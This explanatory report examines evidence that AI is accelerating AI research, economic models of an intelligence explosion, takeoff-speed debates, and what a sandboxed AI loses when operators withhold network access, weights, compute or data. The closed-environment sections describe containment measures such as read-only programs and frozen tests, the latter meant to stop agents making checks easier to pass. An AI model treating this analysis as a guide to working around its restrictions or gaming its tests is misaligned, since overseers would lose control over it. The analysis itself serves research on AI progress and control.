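The best available estimate for the whole company comes from METR, whose researchers had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from mid-August to late October 2026. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, this number had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

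METR judged overall that the pace had about doubled on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's recent estimates were slightly lower. According to Mowshowitz, the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7 times.

METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that three of these finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz thinks someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. The evidence for a lasting acceleration therefore depends a good deal on a few recent models that outsiders can't test.

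METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considered this figure very uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and staff interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, because the employees had put little effort into their answers. It also thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

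METR found only that the growth of Anthropic's computing power had not sped up, not that it had stopped. A company that doubles its pace of progress while adding chips at the usual rate has not shown self-sustaining acceleration, because AI might not be able to keep progress accelerating without the added chips.

The comparison with the past could mislead in either direction. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks with answers that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But Infobae notes that the estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

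Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, and said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

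METR accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it free use of their models (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Not being paid makes its judgement more credible than a company's own, but readers still have to take much of it on trust.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. It found no significant ones in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data, but its view had changed several times as it learned more, and it was not confident in the result. The finding is consistent with Anthropic's complaints about code review, because a bottleneck can keep eight times the code from producing eight times the progress and still allow the pace to double. The finding on data applies to a company that can buy, collect or generate what it needs,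 so we can infer little from it about a system without that access.

People were still central to the process in October 2026. Staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting them, not by working fully autonomously, though METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

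## How fast the feedback could run: an economic model and its numbers

The doubling of pace that METR estimated at Anthropic could be a one-time increase or the start of a continuing rise. Which it is depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next. Cunningham and eight other economists have built a model of this feedback and put rough numbers into it.

### The model

The model begins with algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which measures how little computing power it takes to train an AI to a given level. If a new training method reaches the same level with half the computing power, *A* doubles. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the time needed to train an AI to GPT-2's level by a factor of about 700.

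A higher *A* affects further progress in two ways. The direct effect is that past discoveries can make new ones easier, because researchers have more to build on, or harder, because the easy ones are gone. Better algorithms also raise *C*, the capabilities of AI models, by turning the same chips into a more capable model, which can then help with the research.

Cunningham and colleagues measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Progress here means d*A*/d*t*, the amount by which *A* grows each month. The total elasticity is

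*E* = (direct effect of *A* on progress) + (effect of *A* on *C*) × (effect of *C* on progress)

Suppose a 1% rise in *A* directly raises progress by 0.3% and also raises *C* by 0.5%, and each 1% rise in *C* raises progress by 1%. Then *E* = 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. If models later become more useful in research, so that a 1% rise in *C* raises progress by 1.8%, *E* rises to 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.2.

When *E* = 1, a 10% higher *A* comes with 10% higher progress, so *A* keeps growing by the same percentage each month, which is exponential growth. That percentage shrinks as *A* rises if *E* is below 1, but if *E* is above 1 it increases even with no more people, chips or data, which is self-sustaining acceleration.

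In farming and semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below 1. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion amounts to assuming that the effect through *C* will make up the difference.

### Acceleration and speed

If *E* stays constant, the model reduces to

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *Aᴱ*

where *k* sets the starting pace. Each doubling of *A* then takes 2¹⁻ᴱ times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

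| *E* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings | Runaway point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 42 months | 242 months | none |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months | none |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 70 months | 93 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 17 hours | 24 months | 24 months |

The runaway point is the time at which the formula gives an infinite *A*. In Yudkowsky's 1996 example, each doubling takes half as long as the last, which corresponds to *E* = 2 with a first doubling of two years. No real system becomes infinitely efficient, so something outside the formula has to slow the process before then.

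Self-sustaining acceleration is different from speed. If one company's first doubling takes three months, with *E* = 0.8, and another's takes two years, with *E* = 1.2, only the second has self-sustaining acceleration. But the first becomes a thousand times more efficient in about five years, while the second needs nearly twelve. Extra chips and staff raise *k*, so a rich company can progress very quickly while *E* stays below 1.

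*E* is also unlikely to stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, which could produce "growth spurts" that end once the other parts become the bottleneck. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most become twice as fast.

### Where the 15% comes from

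To compare the model with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition *E* > 1 into a product of three factors:

(return to research) × (effect of *C* on research effort) × (effect of *A* on *C*) > 1

Research effort combines human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into one quantity. The return to research is the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency, the staff of the leading companies and the supply of AI chips have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1.

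To estimate the effect of *A* on *C*, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that METR also used at Anthropic. Across many models, the index rises by about 4.5 points when training compute doubles, or about 6.5 points when it grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.72). They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so they use 6.5 for the effect of *A* on *C*.

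The remaining factor then has to be above 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index has to raise research effort by more than about 15%. At that threshold, a 1% rise in efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index, which raises research effort by 1%, which eventually raises efficiency by another 1%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

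### Where the 9% comes from

Nobody has measured that effect directly, so Cunningham and colleagues work it out from staff surveys. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is

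4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or about 9% per point. To meet the condition over the same stretch, productivity would have had to rise at least ninefold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The calculation also combines two different models, because the survey was about Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. The survey was also about human work, which is only part of research effort. If a company spends a third of its research budget on people, making those people four times as productive raises total effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which is only 3% per point.

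An error in the other direction is also possible, because 9% is an average over more than a year and the condition depends on how much the latest point adds. Suppose productivity rose from 1 to 1.5 over the first eight points and from 1.5 to 4 over the last eight. The average would still be 9%, but the early points would have added about 5% each and the later ones about 13%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been rising like this, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

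They also suggest estimating the effect from what companies spend on running AI for research. Studies from 2023 imply that making a model one point more capable on the index is worth running 16% to 35% more copies of it. At 35%, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers to meet the 15% condition. At 16%, even the entire budget would not be enough.

Companies publish almost nothing about this share, though it seems to be growing very quickly. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If it started at 0.1%, it would now be 10%, still well short of half.

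### How easily the comparison could change

The 15% threshold is about as uncertain as the 9%. It depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ a lot. The table recalculates the threshold for the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, with the other numbers unchanged, including research effort that triples each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
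|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pre-training, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pre-training, frontier models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (pre-training, used in the calculation) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.10 | 7% |

A gain of 9% per point would already be enough under the highest estimate, but the companies would be far from the threshold under the lowest. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold since companies began running so many coding agents, which would lower the return and raise the threshold.

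In a note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the nine economists, call these numbers "very loose" and a first draft. They can name many reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. The comparison of 9% with 15% is therefore weak evidence that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, and we can infer very little from it about how far away the threshold is.

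### If AI did all the research

Today's models do part of the research. The condition becomes simpler if AI does all of it, because the number of AI researchers then depends directly on *A*. An algorithm that halves the computing power needed to run one AI researcher lets a company run twice as many on the same chips. If research effort grows in step with *A*, the last two factors in the product multiply to 1, and only the return to research, which economists call *r*, matters. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below.

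Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that *r* could well be high enough for the feedback to overcome diminishing returns and produce extremely fast progress, even without additional chips. They consider two obstacles, the months it takes to train a new model and the large amount of computing power that experiments use. They reply that better algorithms have made both training and experiments more efficient in the past, so both could keep getting faster along with everything else.

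*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) takes up the question. The 22 researchers who wrote it include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also among them, so the paper is not an independent check on their earlier argument.

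Chan and colleagues first estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (pieces of text) a day. In a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

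For *r*, they rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill from three areas of AI research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. They then calculate how fast progress would speed up, using the formula

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

Here *r* = *λ* / *β*, where *λ* is the effect of more researchers on progress and *β* is how quickly ideas get harder to find. The average estimates are *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, which give *r* = 1.39. This exponent plays the same part as *E* in the earlier example, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, and what now takes a year would then take about five weeks.

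The same formula reaches its runaway point less than two months after progress becomes ten times as fast, so the tenfold speedup is already close to where the formula can't describe anything real.

The estimates of *r* are also less certain than the range of 1.2 to 1.9 suggests. Two of the three have 90% intervals that extend well below 1, one of them down to 0.38. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers in each area, which leaves out neighbouring fields that also contributed.

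A value of 1.40 for *λ* is odd. It means that twice as many researchers would make 2.6 times as much progress, while economists usually assume less than twice as much, because researchers duplicate one another's work. A likely reason, which Chan and colleagues point out, is that computing power grew rapidly during the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers in the estimates may have come from more chips. With *λ* = 1 and the same *β*, the exponent would be 0.99 and progress would not accelerate. That exponent is probably too low, since the historical data constrain the ratio of the two numbers better than either one alone, and a lower *λ* would probably mean a lower *β* as well.

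Other errors could make estimates of *r* too low. Most estimates cover only pre-training and miss improvements in post-training and agent programs. They may also give too little weight to researchers' ability, if many mediocre researchers can't replace one genius.

Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion is possible and that the evidence for it is preliminary. They agree that AI has not yet reached the threshold and think newer systems are probably getting close. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence on how close AI is now.

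The acceleration could be short even with *r* above 1. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* adds two quantities that *r* leaves out: the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, and how far software can improve before reaching its limits.

### Whether experiments would hold it back

Millions of AI researchers would still have to share the same chips for their experiments. How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists often describe this with the formula

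effort = (½ *Lᵖ* + ½ *Xᵖ*)^(1/*p*), where *p* = 1 − 1/*s*

*L* is research labour, *X* is experiment compute, and *s* is the elasticity of substitution, which is high when labour and compute can easily replace each other. At *s* = 1, the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *X*. Suppose the number of researchers grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same.

| How well labour replaces experiments | Growth in research effort |
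|---|---|
| Well (*s* = 2) | 266-fold |
| Moderately (*s* = 1) | 32-fold |
| Poorly (*s* = 0.5) | 2-fold |

With poor substitution, a thousand times the researchers do no more than twice the research, and further growth in their number adds almost nothing.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of the nine economists, tried to estimate *s* in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). They used changes in the price of computing relative to the cost of researchers. If companies shift strongly towards whichever is cheaper, one can probably substitute for the other. The result depended on what counts as a useful experiment. According to Chan and colleagues, the data suggest that an explosion from software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not solve this, because they would make the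 experiments and the largest models more efficient by the same factor, and the experiments would still have to keep pace with the models.

Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow like this. Small experiments can mislead, as the tests of SEAL's training data showed. But researchers already use much smaller models to predict how large ones will perform, and AI researchers might find better ways to do it. In the NanoGPT speedrun, human contributors made a lot of progress with a single chip each, though on a tiny model. The answer matters more than the exact value of *r*, because poor substitution would stop the acceleration even if *r* were 1.9.

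Chips could also be a limit if better algorithms only help in large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that most past algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of *A* and training compute. With 100 units of compute, raising *A* from 10 to 100 makes the AI ten times as capable. Raising it further to 1,000 does nothing until the company gets more chips.

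They also offer the reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because companies kept buying more chips, so nobody had much reason to look for anything else. An AI that had to improve itself on a fixed number of chips would have that reason, and might find algorithms that make better use of small training runs.

A successful company can buy more chips and data, because better models bring in revenue and investment. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 working paper by Tom Davidson and colleagues, combines this economic feedback with technological feedback and finds that the two reinforce each other. Growth can then become explosive even if neither would be enough alone. But the economic feedback is slower, because factories and data centres take years to build. It can also run into opposition. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report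 in The Economist that local protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### The length of a development cycle

The formulas so far treat improvement as continuous, as if every discovery immediately made the researchers better. In practice, an AI's discoveries help it only after someone has tested them, trained a new model and deployed it.

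Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds this delay into a similar model. He defines a recursive reproduction number, which resembles the number of people that each infected person infects in an epidemic:

*R* = *χ* × *a* / *σ*

Here *a* is how much an improvement could raise later research productivity, *χ* is the share of this gain that survives testing, review and release, and *σ* is how much harder the remaining problems have become. If an improvement could raise productivity by 12%, half of that gain survives, and the remaining problems are 5% harder, then *R* = 0.5 × 12 / 5 = 1.2. Gains grow from cycle to cycle when *R* is above 1 and die out when it is below. This threshold is essentially the same as *E* = 1.

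Burtsev's model adds a limit on speed. Each trip round the loop multiplies an extra gain by at most *R*, so if one cycle takes a time *τ*, the gain can't grow faster than at a rate of

ln(*R*) / *τ*

With *R* = 1.2 and a six-month cycle, an extra gain takes at least 23 months to double. Adding researchers or chips can bring a company closer to this minimum, but only a shorter cycle or a higher *R* can lower it. A three-month cycle would halve it to about 11 months.

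A company that has just passed the threshold would therefore notice little at first. Burtsev points out that its progress would look ordinary, while a company well below the threshold could be improving much faster because it had more chips. A steep line on a benchmark chart is compatible with both cases, so telling them apart requires measuring how much each generation of models helps develop the next.

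He also shows that a group of companies can pass the threshold before any one of them does. Suppose each of two companies has an *R* of 0.7 by itself, but gains another 0.4 from every gain of 1 at the other, through published papers, shared tools or people changing jobs. A gain of 1 at both companies then leads to a gain of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 at each.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, reaches a stronger conclusion in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He proves that progress can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the length of each cycle shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If every cycle takes at least a month, at most 24 fit into two years, and each adds a finite amount.

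The case of *E* = 2 shows how much difference this makes. In the continuous formula, with a first doubling of 12 months, *A* becomes infinite after 24 months. If improvements take effect only once a year, and *A* again doubles in the first year, its values at the end of the first five years are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This growth is still explosive by ordinary standards, but after 24 months *A* has grown only sixfold.

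Ord thinks cycles are very unlikely to shrink to nothing. How long a cycle takes depends on what the system is changing. A new way of making chips takes decades, a better pre-training method takes months, and a change to an agent program takes seconds. The quick changes affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects them to run out soon if the model itself stays the same. This is roughly what happened to the self-editing coding agents, whose gains levelled off while their models' weights stayed fixed.

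He sketches a plausible course for an explosion. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace human research allows. It accelerates as AI takes over more of the work and shortens the cycles. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as the system approaches some limit. In this account, the peak rate of progress depends mostly on how short a cycle can be and still produce substantial improvements.

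That cycle is currently fairly long. Chan and colleagues note that the training run alone can take three months or more for a frontier model. Developers can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model through post-training, but nobody knows how much improvement that can produce.

### Faster progress at what?

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow AI capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback requires only narrow capabilities, so *A* could accelerate without AI becoming better at everything. An AI could keep getting better at speeding up training code, and at other easily checked work such as mathematics, while improving much more slowly at tasks where good data are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, though a narrow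 system might also discover a method that helps with everything, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

The choice of measure can also make progress look more dramatic than it is. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord gives a more extreme example, the average time an AI works before it makes a mistake. This becomes infinite when the AI stops making mistakes on the tasks in question, which is impressive but achievable, and a more capable AI could still do harder tasks. He thinks METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, is somewhat like this.

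### Hours, months or years

Researchers argued about the speed of "takeoff", the transition from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable, long before they had any data on it. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected it to take weeks or hours instead of years or decades. He pointed to human evolution, in which fairly small changes to the brain enormously expanded what the species could do, and he thought a single AI project could leave everyone else behind.

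In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. He thought a slow takeoff was the least likely. In his account, a system's rate of improvement equals the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. Once the AI supplies most of the effort, the effort grows with its ability, and the resistance would have to grow at least as fast to prevent an explosion. *E* and *r* describe the same relationship between feedback and difficulty, though Bostrom had no measurements of either.

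The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about whether one project could pull ahead alone. He argued that progress usually consists of many small innovations, which spread among organisations that trade with and copy one another. But he thought growth could still be fast. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he compared the arrival of AI with the earlier shifts to farming and industry, and suggested that the world economy might then take between a week and a month to double. In Burtsev's example, two companies pass the threshold only together, which fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's.

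Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that an AI that is extremely good at AI research will come after a slightly worse one that has already sped up progress. He therefore expected world output to double within four years before it first doubled within one. Even a four-year doubling would be very fast, since output growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. His term "slow takeoff" means that people would see the acceleration coming.

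Events so far look more like Christiano's account. AI has sped up research while still mediocre at large parts of it, and the speedup has grown over more than a year at several companies. This doesn't show that the later stages will be gradual, because Christiano also expected progress to become very fast eventually.

A takeoff within hours or days would need much shorter development cycles than today's. Changes to an agent program are quick enough but have produced limited gains, so a takeoff in hours would require either a way to greatly improve a model without long training or algorithms that cut training from months to minutes. At *E* = 1.2, the tenth doubling in the earlier example takes 3.4 months, and by then *A* has grown a thousandfold. Present evidence makes an acceleration over months or years believable but gives no particular support to one within hours.

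Forecasts differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective computing power, which combines chips and algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster gave it 8%. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, was more confident in its November 2026 update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

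Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gave a 60% or higher chance that an AI could plausibly build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. His forecast is about automation, not the pace of progress afterwards. With an *r* of 0.8, progress would still gradually slow unless the companies kept adding chips.

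## What a closed environment takes away

An AI in a sandbox has only what its operators put inside, and it can't buy more chips or data when it runs short, as a company can. Lack of internet access is one of several restrictions, and often not the most important. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, improved a great deal without web access because it already had what it needed to edit and test its program.

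The table shows roughly what happens when operators withhold one resource and leave the others in place. Building a successor here means training a new model from scratch.

| Resource withheld | Editing the agent program | Training its own weights further | Building a successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write access to its own program | Stops, though it can suggest edits to a person | Little effect | Little effect |
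| Access to its weights | Little effect, if it can still call the model | Stops | Little effect |
| Experiment compute | Small effect | Large effect | Stops for a large model |
| Stored data | Needs some tasks to test on | Leaves only material it can write and check itself | Leaves almost nothing to learn from |
| Live network access | Little effect at first | Little effect at first, except on recent facts | Little effect at first, if the data and chips are inside |

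### Its own program and its weights

Operators can make an agent's program read-only. The agent can still write helper scripts in its working folder and use them until someone clears the folder. It can also write a better version of its program, but that version can't make further changes until a person installs it.

Operators can also lock only the tests that check an agent's work. In *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues gave agents six hours to build a small mathematical model of El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific. The agents first wrote their own tests of what makes a good model. The system then froze those tests, so the agents could run them but not edit them. Six of the twelve agents still built models that scored higher than a published one. Locking the tests therefore doesn't have to prevent progress, and it stops an agent from making them easier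 to pass.

Most agents have no access to their own weights, including the self-editing coding agents and the agents in the NanoGPT speedrun. Such an agent can change its program, write training code and train other models, but it can't build what it learns into its own weights. It has to keep notes and reread them whenever it needs them.

### Why computing power limits large models most

An agent can test an edit to its program without any training, using only calls to the model and an ordinary computer. Operators have to allow those calls for the agent to do anything useful, so they already supply most of what it needs for these tests. They can slow the testing by limiting the number of calls.

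Training a large model is very different. By a common rule of thumb, it takes about

6 × *N* × *D*

calculations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and learns from 20 trillion tokens. That comes to 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations. If an H100 chip manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, 10,000 chips need about five weeks, while eight chips need about 119 years. The same eight chips could train the small NanoGPT model about a thousand times a day.

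A closed system could try to make up for its lack of chips with better algorithms. A thousandfold gain in efficiency would cut the 119 years to about six weeks. But if efficiency triples every year, that gain would take more than six years, and that pace came from many companies with large clusters. A system with eight chips would also have to find methods for large models by testing them only on small ones.

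*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much time and computing matter. It has 26 long engineering tasks, such as writing fast programs for AI chips and training small language models. A score of 0 means no better than the starting solution, and 100 is an estimate of the best attainable result. Each doubling of the time limit added about five points for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, while the last doubling added eleven for Claude Fable 5.2.

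In a separate test, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had to train a small model to handle longer texts. Halving their time lowered their scores by about 18 points, compared with between five and six points on a task that only required putting a program's functions in a better order. The two AIs also had less time to think, so these figures don't isolate the effect of having less compute for experiments, but they fit the expectation that this limit hurts work involving training more.

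Extra chips help less when experiments are small. METR found that its speedrun agents spent their budget for model calls about twice as fast with 32 chips as with eight. The agents' experiments also seemed slightly more ambitious with 32 chips.

### What a system can do with stored data

The El Niño agents had no internet connection and only 35 years of observations, from 1980 to 2014. The best of them, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 0.515, compared with 0.378 for the published model. Most of the agents' models were also better than the published one at forecasting 2015 to 2024, years missing from their data. Zhang and colleagues ran the best agent again with the calendar years hidden, and it still built a competitive model, so it probably wasn't just recalling the weather record. A closed system can evidently learn something new about the outside world from data people have already collected.

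Stored results may also be more useful for AI research than a search engine. In a pilot experiment, *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) had models predict the results of language model training runs. Agents built on two different models could search papers and public code. Their average errors were 0.111 and 0.108 when they also had records of related runs, and 0.139 and 0.216 when they didn't. Given the records and training code but no search, each model did about as well in a single request as the agents with full access (0.101 and 0.108). The pilot had only about 50 questions, but it suggests that a company's archive of past experiments could be one of the most useful things to leave in a sandbox or remove from it.

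A prepared collection can even replace the web for training a model to search the web. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a research agent with eight billion weights entirely offline, using 66,000 questions with answers and 33,000 example research sessions. It was competitive with 30-billion-weight agents trained with live tools.

Stored data is less reliable for testing whether a solution will work elsewhere. In *OWE-Bench*, agents' solutions scored 18 points higher on the cases they could see than on hidden ones. The gap was much larger when the hidden cases came from somewhere new. In one task, agents had to find a way to recognise faulty bearings from a machine's vibrations. Every solution scored perfectly on the data provided, but they averaged only 33 on machines the agents had not seen.

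More checking didn't solve this. Cole and colleagues had agents spend another hour on finished solutions to two of the tasks, and told some of the agents to test every change carefully against the cases they had. Those agents rejected more of their own changes but scored no better on the hidden cases.

### How much hints helped in the speedrun

Another way to estimate what a closed system lacks is to give it the missing knowledge and see how much it improves. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) did this with 19 steps from the NanoGPT speedrun. An agent received the code of one record and tried to match the next. Some agents received only this code, while others also received hints about what the human contestants had changed, in the form of pseudocode (an outline of the new code), a description in plain text, or a short paper.

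The score was the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovered:

share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If people had cut the time from 300 seconds to 280 and the agent cut it to 290, the agent recovered half of that improvement. The researchers tried five ways of searching for a solution, so the table gives the lowest and highest average for each kind of hint.

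| Hints | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | at most 20% | at most 20% |
| Pseudocode | 40–43% | 7–20% |
| Text description | 16–26% | 6–10% |
| Short paper | 12–25% | 9–20% |
| Pseudocode and text | 27–38% | 20–28% |
| All three | 24–46% | 24–41% |

With all three hints, Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered 14–26% of the human speed-up and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 10–31%. Hints could more than double an agent's result, but even with a full description of the answer, the agent recovered less than half of the speed-up. The agents often couldn't turn the idea into working code. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs.

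Errors also accumulated. In one experiment, o3-mini was given every hint but had to build on its own earlier code instead of on the human record. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third.

One record depended on FlexAttention, a software tool that may have come out too late for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to have learned about it in training. The researchers added an explanation of the tool, with examples, to the agents' instructions, but this did not help. The share recovered fell from 10% to 6% for o3-mini and from 9% to 7% for DeepSeek-R1.

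The models date from early 2025, and later agents have found real speedrun improvements without hints, so these percentages are weak evidence of current ability. The hints also gave the agents more help than an internet connection normally would, because they specified the change that worked. An agent searching the internet can find that change only if someone has already published it.

Published ideas save people a lot of work. METR roughly estimates that speedrun contributors spent about two hours per 1% gain when they imported an existing technique, not counting the time other people spent inventing it, and about eight times as long when they invented one themselves. Prime Intellect's agents also benefited by combining ideas that contestants were posting at the time. Losing network access is therefore likely to slow an AI most when many other people are working on the same problem and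 sharing their results.

### Research agents with and without the web

In 2026 several groups compared the same agents with and without access to outside information. The largest comparison was in *OWE-Bench*, where five models did all 26 tasks both ways. With access, the models could search and read a stored copy of the web from 1 October 2026. The average score was 0.003 higher with access, on a scale with a maximum of 1 (95% confidence interval −0.011 to 0.018).

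Agents used the web in only 13% of these runs, so Cole and colleagues told two of the models to research earlier work before writing any code. The models did so in 79 of 80 runs, but their average score was the same as without web access. Most of the web ideas they used were not new to them, since 132 of the 180 that ended up in a solution also appeared in the same model's offline runs.

The web was most useful for small technical facts. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 had already planned a faster program for a new chip but didn't know the exact form of an instruction. It looked this up and had a faster program working nine minutes later.

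This result is less surprising because the researchers accepted only tasks that would still require a lot of engineering after an agent had adapted public work. Neither group could download software, data or models, so the comparison measures only the value of reading the web.

In the El Niño study, access to scientific papers led the best agent to build a simpler model that was closer to established theory, but its best score hardly changed. Access to outside data lowered its score because the agent fitted the model to a different temperature index from the one in the task. Zhang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so they could have missed a small benefit.

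*MagTrace* (2026) studied a task that seems to depend much more on reading: finding out from scientific papers how the atoms in a material line up magnetically. An agent with full access to the literature clearly beat answers from memory when it used Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 5. With the newer models Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, its lead was too small to be certain, partly because these models could already give some of the answers from memory.

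The engineering tasks lasted at most 18 hours and the El Niño task six, so they show only what agents lose when they briefly lack a connection. A system cut off for a year would miss the discoveries other people made during that time.

### What a model already knows

Disconnecting a model from the network doesn't remove what it learned in training. METR's first speedrun agents, for example, seemed to remember records set after the one they started from. That record dated from November 2024, while Claude Opus 4.7's training data ran to January 2026. When METR asked, both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 could name specific improvements made between those dates.

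GPT-5.5 didn't mention any later records, but several of its changes closely resembled improvements used in them. METR couldn't determine whether it had remembered these improvements or found them independently. METR concluded that this knowledge had probably helped the agents do much better.

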